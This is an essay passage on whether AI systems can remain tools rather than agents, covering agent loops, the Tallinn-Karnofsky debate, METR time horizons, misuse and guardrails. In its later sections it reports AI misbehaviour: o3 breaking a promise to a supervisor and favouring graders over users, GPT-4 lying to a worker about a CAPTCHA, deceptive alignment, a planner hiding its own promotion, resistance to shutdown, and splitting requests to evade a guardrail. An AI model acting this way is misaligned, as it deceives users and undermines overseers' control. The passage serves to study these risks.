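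All this evidence concerns agents that ask permission, and a pure tool might do better. Someone who has to type the command or mix the chemicals spends longer on each step than someone who clicks a button, and so has more time to check it. But people can carry out a step without being able to evaluate it, as when a technician follows a protein recipe perfectly with no idea what the protein does. The extra time for checking also slows the work, so there is pressure to shorten it.

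Checking takes skill too, and people mostly keep a skill by using it. They can lose an ability they hand over to a machine, which is called deskilling. A programmer who has spent five years approving code may be worse at spotting a subtle fault than one who has spent that time writing it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), recalls that working through rough early versions of two famous proofs forced him to understand them well enough to explain them to others. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that reviewers may lose that depth of understanding when they get polished answers on demand.

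### Checking a proof without trusting its author

A person can check the answers to some questions without trusting the source or having much skill. Bostrom pointed out that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful when an answer is hard to find and easy to verify, and gave mathematical proof as an example. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s.

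The computer scientist Leslie Valiant's conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for each way of picking a single entry from every row and column. A table with 20 rows has more than two billion billion such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that avoids computing them all. Valiant conjectured that no combination of additions and multiplications gives such a shortcut for the permanent.

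*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow on Computational Complexity, explains the result. Anthropic's paper proves that any such calculation for a table with *n* rows needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for large *n*, where *c* is a positive constant and logarithms are base 2. This grows faster than any polynomial *n*^*k*, which equals 2^(*k* log *n*), because the exponent in the bound is *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) times log *n*, and *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) eventually exceeds any fixed *k*.

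People can know that both proofs are valid without following them, because the proofs come with versions in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step against fixed rules. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), wrote that this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally require. Human mathematicians rely on trust more than outsiders may suppose. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding some celebrated theorems in his own field, even after hearing lectures by the people who proved them, and accepted that others had presumably read the proofs.

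Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. Persuasive prose can lead a human reader to overlook a missing step, but Lean will still reject the proof. The length of the proof hardly matters either. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an AI-written proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis published a few days earlier runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second without breaks would need more than six months to finish it.

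A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 makes this point about Anthropic's 73,000 lines of Lean in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean verifies each deduction but cannot detect that a condition was left out or a definition changed. For example, calculations in Valiant's conjecture are allowed to reuse intermediate results. If the formal definition had forbidden that, Lean would still have accepted a proof of the weaker theorem. But the theorem and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so checking them is manageable for an expert.

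A correct theorem may also fail to describe the physical world. In the 2012 comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, one reader noted that an encryption scheme can have a thoroughly checked security proof and still be insecure. The proof may treat the computer as an abstract machine, while an attacker measures the real one's running time or radiation. Someone who asks a tool for a safe bridge or a safe AI can at best get a proof about a model of it, and must judge separately whether the model is good enough.

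### Judging research advice

Few questions have answers that can be formally checked. If an AI recommends one of two research projects, the user cannot run a program to find out whether the recommendation is right. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, names research advice as a task "without uniquely verifiable solutions" and wants better ways to test models on it. Research advice is also one of the main things people would want from a tool-like AI.

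*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree about such choices. An AI model wrote research proposals for a set of questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

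For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that human researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time on these pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. These were the clearer cases, so 77% overstates how often experts agree on research choices in general.

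The experts may have had too little time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that the model wrote little before answering and could not search the web. More effort might raise both figures. But a busy person using a tool may not spend much more than ten minutes on its advice either. The rise from 53% to 68% suggests that discussing the advice with a colleague would be worth the time.

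Good presentation makes advice harder for the user to judge. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with work that researchers in the same fields later published. In blind reviews of samples, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A reader from outside the field, who can judge the writing but not the method, might not notice the weakness the experts found.

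Expert opinion can also be wrong. *rTaste* (2026) describes a study in which researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human experts. When other researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared. Most advice is never tested this way, because people follow one recommendation and do not learn how the alternative would have turned out.

Asking a second AI for its opinion does not yet solve the problem. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals whose methods human reviewers had already scored for soundness. *rTaste* summarises the result as showing that language models are strongly biased towards approval when they judge such proposals. A reviewer with this bias would add to a user's confidence without catching many of the mistakes.

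### Which uses remain safe

Advice is safest when the user can recognise a bad answer and a mistake would do little harm. Directions, a draft letter or an explanation of a familiar subject meet both conditions, as does much of what people now ask chatbots for. Formal proofs are also safe to accept from an untrusted source, provided that someone reads the theorem. Solutions to puzzles like Rubik's Cube are safe too, because the user can make the moves and see whether they work. The user would still need a proof to accept a claim that no shorter solution exists.

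Much scientific and technical advice can be tested where a failure would do little harm. A laboratory can test a proposed protein on cells long before anyone gives it to a patient, and a programmer can run suggested code on a computer that holds nothing valuable. The safety of the advice then depends largely on how thorough the tests are. Testing doesn't protect other people from a user who wants to do harm, because correct advice can help that user too.

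When testing every answer would take too much work, Bostrom suggested testing a random sample. If a tool has given 1,000 answers and experts find no mistakes in 100 chosen at random, most of the rest are probably right. But he warned that a deceptive oracle could answer correctly whenever it expected people to be able to check, and mislead them on other questions. A good record on proofs and protein shapes would then be weak evidence for its advice on matters that nobody can test. Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no motive to deceive would resolve this concern, but only for a tool that really has no goals.

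Advice is least safe to act on when the stakes are high and the only real test is to follow it and wait. Examples include strategy in a war or a financial crisis, and the design of a more powerful AI, which is where Karnofsky hoped a tool would help most. AI researchers could ask for proofs about parts of a design and run experiments on small versions, but they would still have to decide which properties to prove and whether the small versions were a fair guide to the large one. The experts in *TASTE* often disagreed on these kinds of judgement.

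## Can people turn a tool into an agent?

The case for tools has so far assumed that a person decides whether to act on the AI's advice. Tallinn objected in May 2011, in emails that he and Karnofsky published, that anyone could easily remove that person from the process. He described an oracle powerful enough to improve itself but with no drive to do so. It would be safe only until somebody, on purpose or through a bug, connected it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them.

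### How the master program works

A modern version needs a language model and about six lines of code:

```
history = [goal]
repeat:
    action = ask_model(history)
    if action == "finished": stop
    result = run(action)
    history = history + [action, result]
```

The history starts with the user's goal. `ask_model` sends the whole history to the model to get the next command, and `run` carries out that command on a computer. The last line adds the command and its result to the history, and the loop repeats.

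Suppose the goal is to count the photos in a holiday folder and save the number in a file called count.txt. On the first turn, the model proposes listing the contents of a folder named "holiday". The code runs the command and gets an error because no folder has exactly that name. On the second turn, the model's input includes the error, and the model proposes searching for any folder with "holiday" in its name. The search finds "Holiday 2026", which contains two photos and a PDF of train tickets. On the third turn, the model proposes writing "2" in count.txt, and the code does so. When the code calls the model once more, the model replies "finished" and the loop stops.

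The model supplied nearly all the intelligence. It wrote the commands, found a way round the error and judged that a PDF of train tickets is not a photo. The loop added affordances, because `run` can change files, and autonomy, because nobody approved the steps. It also kept the user's goal and the earlier results in the model's input, so the system as a whole continued towards the same outcome after a setback. Without the loop, the model would have produced only the first command.

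The master program is easier to write for some tools than for others. Turning Karnofsky's planner into an agent only requires replacing `report` with `execute` and running it in a loop. With his two-line predictor, the master program would also have to supply the candidate actions. If each action is sending an ordinary internet packet, which holds up to 1,500 bytes, there are 2^12,000 different full-sized packets, far too many to try. A language model removes this difficulty because it can suggest a few sensible actions as well as predict their results.

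Programmers use loops that are not much more complex. In *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, Gulati (2025) counts 100 lines in the core loop of mini-SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software using only typed commands.

### What Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky first replied that people would not want to turn a tool into an agent. Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless the owner connects the car as a "master", a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". On 25 May Tallinn asked him whether adding such a loop would be rather trivial. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered. He was unsure how much the finished agent could do, since a program that can only send data might achieve less than a healthy person with plenty of money. But he thought the counter-argument was probably correct that a clever enough system would find a way to overpower people, much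 as people found ways to kill elephants.

Karnofsky conceded most of the engineering point, but not that anyone would build the loop before it was safe. He thought people connect software to something that acts only when they are very confident in the result. Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance both that the first AGI would be a tool with no side effects and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. By the end of the exchange, Karnofsky thought they disagreed mainly about philosophy and about how people would use such a system, and much less about computer science.

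Karnofsky worried more about the tool's owner than about the loop. He wrote that a greedy or unethical owner would ask the tool for superweapons and take control of the world before anyone else had a similar tool. Such a person would be very unwilling to let the tool act alone. Tallinn agreed that someone could use an oracle in this way, but added that a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question might destroy the world in the process.

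### From GPT-3 to trained agents

Karnofsky's prediction about people proved wrong once capable language models arrived. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI giving outsiders access to its model GPT-3, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it work by itself. Others sketched fuller designs, in which code would prompt the model to list possible actions and predict what each would achieve, then search for the best sequence. GPT-3 was too poor at predicting consequences for such designs to work.

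The idea became popular in spring 2023 with AutoGPT, a program by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On AutoGPT* (2023), it used GPT-4 to list tasks, put them in order and carry them out with a web browser and other software, while a separate memory tracked progress. It soon topped the rankings on the code-sharing site GitHub. The investor Yohei Nakajima had GPT-4 write the code for a similar program, BabyAGI. Somebody set up a version of AutoGPT called ChaosGPT with instructions to destroy humanity, and one commenter reported that the most common trial task was to make paperclips.

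These agents did little harm because they accomplished little. Mowshowitz found hardly any real accomplishments apart from some market research. AutoGPT tended to lose track of its task, leave work half-finished or get stuck repeating itself. Agents looked slightly more capable in tests later that year. The GPT-4 agents in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) could operate Amazon's cloud service and correct some of their errors, but they also typed invalid commands, and the testers had a rule for ending runs in which an agent kept repeating itself. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, GPT-4 succeeded only 14% of the time, according to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026).

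Small errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a 50-step task only 8% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, it will succeed 61% of the time, and with 99.9% accuracy, it will succeed 95% of the time. A model can therefore answer single questions well and still be a poor agent. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 95% of the coding questions from the company's research interview when given up to 100 attempts at each. It failed all 100 trials of longer tasks, such as setting up another language model on a rented computer, although it completed some of the steps.

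Developers closed much of this gap by training models to act. A wrapped tool is a model that learned to produce text and was then placed in a loop. A trained agent has also practised in such a loop, where reinforcement learning made it more likely to use sequences of commands that completed the task.

METR (2024) measured how much training and scaffolding each improved versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a collection of agent tasks. OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after the initial text-prediction stage raised its score by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's better prompts, better tools and extra computation per task added less. The study predates most reinforcement learning on long tasks, so it probably understates what training can do.

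Even specialised scaffolds now seem to add little to a well-trained model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 no advantage over METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. One of those scaffolds only takes an action, checks the result and repeats. SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems, also has a ranking in which every model runs in the same minimal loop.

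METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
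| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The first two rows come from an older version of METR's task set. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so the longest horizons are the least certain.

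Training to act explains only part of this growth, because the later models also know more and reason better. But the timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and supply a reward. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth was about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold a year before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of spending on computation.

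Tallinn was therefore right that the loop is trivial, but building a competent agent took several more years of training. A much stronger predictor might need less of that training, because it could accurately predict which command an expert would type next.

A wrapped tool is also easier than a trained agent to turn back into a tool, because deleting the loop is enough. A trained agent without its loop can no longer act, but it keeps whatever tendencies it learned from acting.

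### Planning ability held in reserve

Some people worry that good tools will make the arrival of agents more sudden, a problem Mowshowitz calls an "agent overhang". If developers spend ten years improving systems that only plan and answer, and somebody then adds the part that lets them act, the first real agent will already be extremely capable. People will have had no weaker agents from which to learn what goes wrong. Mowshowitz would have preferred that AIs not be agents at all, but he was sure that people would turn them into agents anyway. He concluded that it was better to do so in 2023, while the results were still harmless.

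A crude agent with a goal and little foresight could use a planning tool without containing it, by sending it difficult questions as a person would. The agent might gain more from the answers than a person would. If a tool improves from slightly below human level at planning to human level, people gain little because they could already plan that well, but an agent that plans poorly would gain a lot.

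It is uncertain how much more capable people can make a finished model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to do this, including scaffolds, access to software and light additional training. For each improvement, they estimated how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. According to a summary by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, some techniques were equivalent to using 10 to 100 times as much training computation, and one agent scaffold was equivalent to using about 10 times as much.

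METR's comparisons suggest that less capability remains to be unlocked, at least by scaffolding, since the more elaborate scaffolds of 2026 did no better than simple ones. But they don't rule out gains from techniques not yet invented. *Auto-Enhance*, a proposal for a new benchmark, raises the possibility of an advance comparable to chain-of-thought, the discovery that models answer better if they first write out their reasoning. Such an advance might turn models that anyone can already download into competent agents.

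One commenter found Mowshowitz's argument circular because his evidence that people would not refrain from building agents was AutoGPT, which nobody had seriously tried to stop. The objection was fair in 2023, but it is much weaker now that the leading developers train and sell agents themselves.

Mowshowitz's remedy also has drawbacks. Building weak agents early teaches everyone how to build strong ones, and the warnings help only if somebody acts on them. The incidents of 2026 partly support him, because they left investigators plenty of evidence and led Anthropic to restrict its own tests.

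### Misuse without a loop

The owner Karnofsky feared would not need an agent. Karnofsky imagined such a person having the tool calculate a way to take over the world, checking that the plan was quick and likely to work, and reading it off the screen. His doubt about the master program strengthens this worry, because if a rich and healthy person can do more in the world than a program that only sends data, then that person following the tool's plan is more dangerous than the program acting alone.

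A tool provides knowledge but no labour. Someone with a correct recipe for a poison still has to buy the ingredients, mix them and avoid getting caught. Someone who wants to seize a country usually needs thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or talk to the police. Agents could do part of that work without objecting, so keeping AI as a tool would preserve an important obstacle. The need for labour is a much smaller obstacle to crimes that one person can commit with a computer and the right information, such as exploiting an unknown security flaw. Karnofsky's superweapons would also weaken this obstacle to violence, since their owner would need fewer helpers.

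### Keeping control of the tool

A developer can keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on its own servers and let other people only send it questions. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can train the model to act or train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. The improvements that Davidson and colleagues describe can raise a model's abilities long after its safety tests, which makes publication riskier than it may look at the time. Keeping the weights private prevents this only as long as nobody steals them and nobody else publishes a similar model. It doesn't prevent the loop, because `ask_model` also works over the internet, which is how AutoGPT used GPT-4.

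The company running the model can also try to block harmful uses, but it can learn little from a single step. A request to list the files in a folder looks the same whether the user wants to count somebody's holiday photos or steal them. A filter would need to examine the whole history of requests, which a careful criminal could spread over several accounts. Harmful plans are easier to recognise when they are complete, but even then a list of security flaws is useful both to a company that wants to fix them and to a thief.

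*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a guardrail that judges each answer by its likely effect instead of its subject. The system estimates the probability *p* of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold *α* or more. If *α* is 1, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because the log-odds increase by 2.3. It allows an answer that makes the harm one and a half times as likely, because they increase by 0.4.

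A patient user might exploit that difference. Ten answers that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 175, though each would pass on its own. Bengio and his co-authors define a separate limit for the combined risk of everything the system releases, but their safety argument covers only danger from the predictor itself and excludes deliberate misuse and questions designed to fool the system.

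The guardrail is one way to make the tool itself judge requests, and commenters on *On AutoGPT* tried a much cruder one. They asked language models whether an assistant that ended cancer by killing all life on Earth had satisfied the person who asked it to end cancer. One reader counted two of GPT-3's four answers as technically yes. Another had GPT-4 classify its own four answers as yes or no, and it classified them all as no. Four answers from each model are weak evidence, but they suggest that better models are better at judging this sort of blunder.

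An agent could use a predictor to estimate the consequences of its actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Scientist AI predictor first estimates the likely consequences. The predictor's designers expect such uses. They state that their guarantees do not preclude using it inside an agentic system, and they leave the safety of agents built on it to other work.

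Any such judge is open to an objection like Tallinn's. If adding a loop is trivial, so is deleting the line of code that calls the judge. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but a person who has the weights can retrain the model. The judge therefore protects people only when someone other than the would-be wrongdoer controls the code.

Limiting the tool to approved users gives the company that kind of control. It can verify who they are, look for suspicious patterns across their questions and close accounts. Limiting access helps least against the person who worried Karnofsky most, the tool's owner, who already has access. It may even make matters worse, since the owner's advantage grows when fewer other people have the tool. Karnofsky thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user, by which he meant above all someone willing to accept checks by other people.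 A company might accept such checks by letting outside inspectors read a log of its own staff's questions.

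## Could a tool become an agent without anyone intending it?

Controlling who may use a tool doesn't help if the tool becomes an agent by accident. Writers on AI risk have described four ways this could happen. A planner might recommend that its users put it in charge, training might create a goal inside a model, a model might copy the goals of the people whose writing it learned to predict, or developers might reward a chatbot for its effect on readers.

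### When the best plan uses the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong considers a tool that searches for the best plan its owner could carry out with the money, energy and influence available. The AI itself is also one of the owner's resources. If it is cleverer than anyone on the staff, the best plan for almost any goal will have the AI do the work, so the tool may recommend that its owner turn it into an agent.

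Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI tool for the cheapest way to keep the shelves full. Reading the tool's forecasts and placing orders by hand would take ten hours a week, worth £150. A part-time manager would cost £300. Connecting the tool to the supplier's ordering page and running it every hour would cost £20. The tool recommends the connection, and the shopkeeper has good reason to agree.

None of this requires a motive, because the program ranked three plans by cost and would have put a competitor's software first if that had been cheaper. Armstrong adds that a tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. Deliberate concealment would require a motive, but a long plan could also obscure the promotion by accident. As in Yudkowsky's example of the overwritten music, a program that doesn't represent the fact that people care who is in control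 has no basis for mentioning the promotion in a summary.

The change from tool to agent may also be harder to recognise than a request for a password. Armstrong suggests that a complicated plan could copy the AI's software into another system, or lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. If a shopkeeper asks the tool for advice every hour and types in each order without reading it, the tool is effectively an agent, even though nobody connected it to another system.

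One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would keep running afterwards. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" ends only the calculation, and the suggested plan can still involve running the AI for years. Users could ask only for plans that people can carry out without further help from an AI, but they would lose many useful plans, and somebody would have to decide whether consulting the AI every hour counts as help.

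A better reply is that the shopkeeper can say no, since most people would understand a proposal to give an AI control of an account much more easily than a proposal to manufacture an unfamiliar protein. Armstrong also conceded that he could be sure of his conclusion only in a toy example, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would take much longer. Another commenter thought future tools would probably be improved versions of existing ones, which had not turned themselves into agents.

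A tool may be most likely to become an agent gradually. A reader asked Armstrong how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Anthropic took such a step when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and it had data to support the decision. A tool that gave honest advice about efficiency would often recommend such steps, and each could be sensible on its own.

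### Goals that form in training

The planner in Armstrong's argument has no goals of its own, but training might give it some. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that training produces without any designer specifying it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how it could arise.

Training is a kind of search, because it repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction improves the score. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting network might itself contain an inner optimiser, a process that searches for ways to achieve some goal. Training measures only the network's outputs, so this goal can differ from the one the developers had in mind. A common analogy is evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who plan for many other things and often use contraception.

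A network trained to solve mazes might come to contain a search procedure. If it is trained on only 50 mazes, it can memorise the routes. With a billion mazes it cannot store them all, so a compact procedure for exploring paths will score better. That procedure can find a way to anything it treats as the target. If the exit was green in every training maze, the network may be searching for green things, and its developers will not find out until they test it on a maze with a green object away from the exit.

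Reinforcement learning has produced similar mistakes, such as the video-game agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, state that agents often show unintended goal-directed behaviour outside their training conditions. They studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Their findings support the claim that training can produce the wrong goal, but they don't establish that the agents contain a search, because an agent can run to the right out of something closer to habit.

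For systems that only predict, a better comparison is a classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray, which was a good clue in its training data. Like the coin agent, it gave right outputs for the wrong reason, but it did not favour answers that would bring about a particular outcome, such as sending more patients to one hospital.

Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about what they called deceptive alignment. A predictor could contain an inner optimiser with a lasting goal and enough knowledge to work out that it is in training. Wrong answers would cause training to change the optimiser's weights, and perhaps its goal, so it would answer correctly until a wrong answer served the goal better. Its training scores would be the same as an honest predictor's, so there would be no errors for training to correct.

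The best reply is that training would not encourage deception either. A deceptive predictor has to work out the right answer and then decide whether to give it. The second step uses part of the network without making predictions more accurate. This makes a deceptive predictor less likely, but a large network may have capacity to spare. The reply is strongest if developers use consequence-invariant training, in which the real effects of a model's outputs never influence which model they select.

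### Imitating people who have goals

A language model learns to predict the writing of people who had goals, so it doesn't need to develop a goal from nothing.

A model might be asked to continue a story that begins, "Anna learned that her boss would replace her on Monday. That night she opened his email and". In the most likely continuations, Anna tries to keep her job. To predict them well, the model has to represent what Anna wants, what she knows and which schemes might work. It can do this without sharing her goal, just as a novelist can write convincingly about a murderer. If the next input is half of a weather report, the model completes the report and retains nothing of Anna's scheme.

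The danger comes from how people use the continuation. Suppose the input describes an AI assistant whose owner is about to switch it off. The story might well continue with the assistant trying to prevent this. If a scaffold runs that continuation as a command, the system actually makes the attempt. If the system can only display text, the continuation might be a plea or a lie addressed to the actual owner, so the system can have an effect without network access.

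*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a test in which GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A person might have invented the same excuse, but one episode is not enough to tell how much of the behavior came from imitating people and how much came from other training.

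The same page gives a more ordinary example of imitation overriding instructions. Models told to answer "I don't know" still make things up, apparently when an invented answer looks more like the text they learned from. That is a fault in a tool, but inventing a date or a book title is very different from pursuing a goal.

A defender of tools can reply that copied goals don't last. The same model will write the boss's emails as readily as Anna's, and two characters with opposite aims don't make one agent. But developers train a chatbot to respond as the same helpful assistant in every conversation, so any unwanted goals that come with that character will persist too. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by training their predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

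Imitation could also introduce goals that aren't human. A user who wanted better science might ask a predictive model to continue a research paper dated 2045. If the model predicts that AIs will be writing most papers by then, the most accurate continuation is what such an AI would write. The user would get an imitation of a system that nobody has built or tested, including whatever aims the model predicts it would have.

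### Rewarding an answer for its effect

A model that has only learned to predict text may flatter people now and then, because people do. Reinforcement learning can turn this into a habit if developers reward the answers that human raters like. Bengio observes that raters can be deceived or left uninformed as well as flattered.

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, shows how quickly such a habit can spread. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait *z* is Cov(*w*, *z*) divided by the average of *w*, where *w* measures how strongly selection favours each individual. The covariance is positive when selection tends to favour individuals with more of the trait.

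Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and each round of training favours flattering answers 1.5 times as strongly as others. The average of *w* is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.08/1.1, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%. After ten such rounds it is 94%. Real training is more complicated, but small advantages accumulate in the same way.

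*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the researchers constructed a trait that was correlated with the quality of an action but played no part in the reward. They varied the strength of the correlation and how common the trait was at the start, and the equation closely tracked the trait's changes. A chatbot could acquire a confident tone in the same way. If raters reward only correct answers, and those answers happen to sound more confident, training will make all its answers sound more confident.

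Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a trait that is completely absent from a model, however closely that trait would correlate with reward. But text prediction trains a model to imitate, which gives it at least a small tendency to flatter, scheme or protect itself. Reinforcement learning can then make whichever of these earns reward more common.

Flattery alone is weak evidence of agency, since a chatbot may praise every poem it sees without modelling the poet's feelings. A model is closer to being an agent if it works out what the judge of its answers wants and changes its behaviour to match.

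### Testing for reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for reward-seeking. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs, and a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to satisfy graders or users, because they usually want the same thing. A working program, for example, pleases both. Telling the model in its instructions that the two disagree isn't a reliable test either, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

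The researchers therefore trained the model on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, to change its beliefs. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users who preferred ordinary loops. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did normal programming tasks. If the first copy uses more list comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over its users'.

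The researchers trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader's preference and half about the other party's. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, because the model might simply have copied the description. The researchers repeated the test with two other questions of programming style, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of the users. They compared several versions of o3 from different points in one long reinforcement learning run.

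Versions of the model from later in training sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 sets of programming tasks. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, or between either of them and the European law, the results changed comparatively little during training. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

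Programming style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
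| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the large change came from the documents about honesty, which brought the rate down to 9%. The model behaves honestly when it believes that honesty is rewarded, but this honesty depends on the grader and may not last where the model believes nobody is grading.

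*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar effect in a second test, where the model was penalised for refusing to falsify reports to a regulator. It also gives an example of the behaviour without any invented documents. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

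The researchers checked their method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. The average shift towards the grader was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

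The findings are limited because the versions of o3 tested had received no safety training, so they were not the model the public used. The tests also covered mainly programming, where graders are often easy to notice, and the effect varied from one set of tasks to another. The researchers could not rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents made the grader more persuasive.

vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce the effect. Even so, the finding counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward.

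### Why varied training may matter

The difference between o3 and Olmo raises the question of which kinds of training encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments.

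Suppose a developer can run a million practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can get a million attempts' worth of practice. If the developer spreads them evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick gets at most 1,000 attempts, while a general strategy, such as working out how the grader assigns points, can still draw on all million.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments training needs before reward-seeking takes over. This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that reward-seeking improves performance on average, and that it carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills do. The model also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, which the essay lists among the model's unrealistic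 features.

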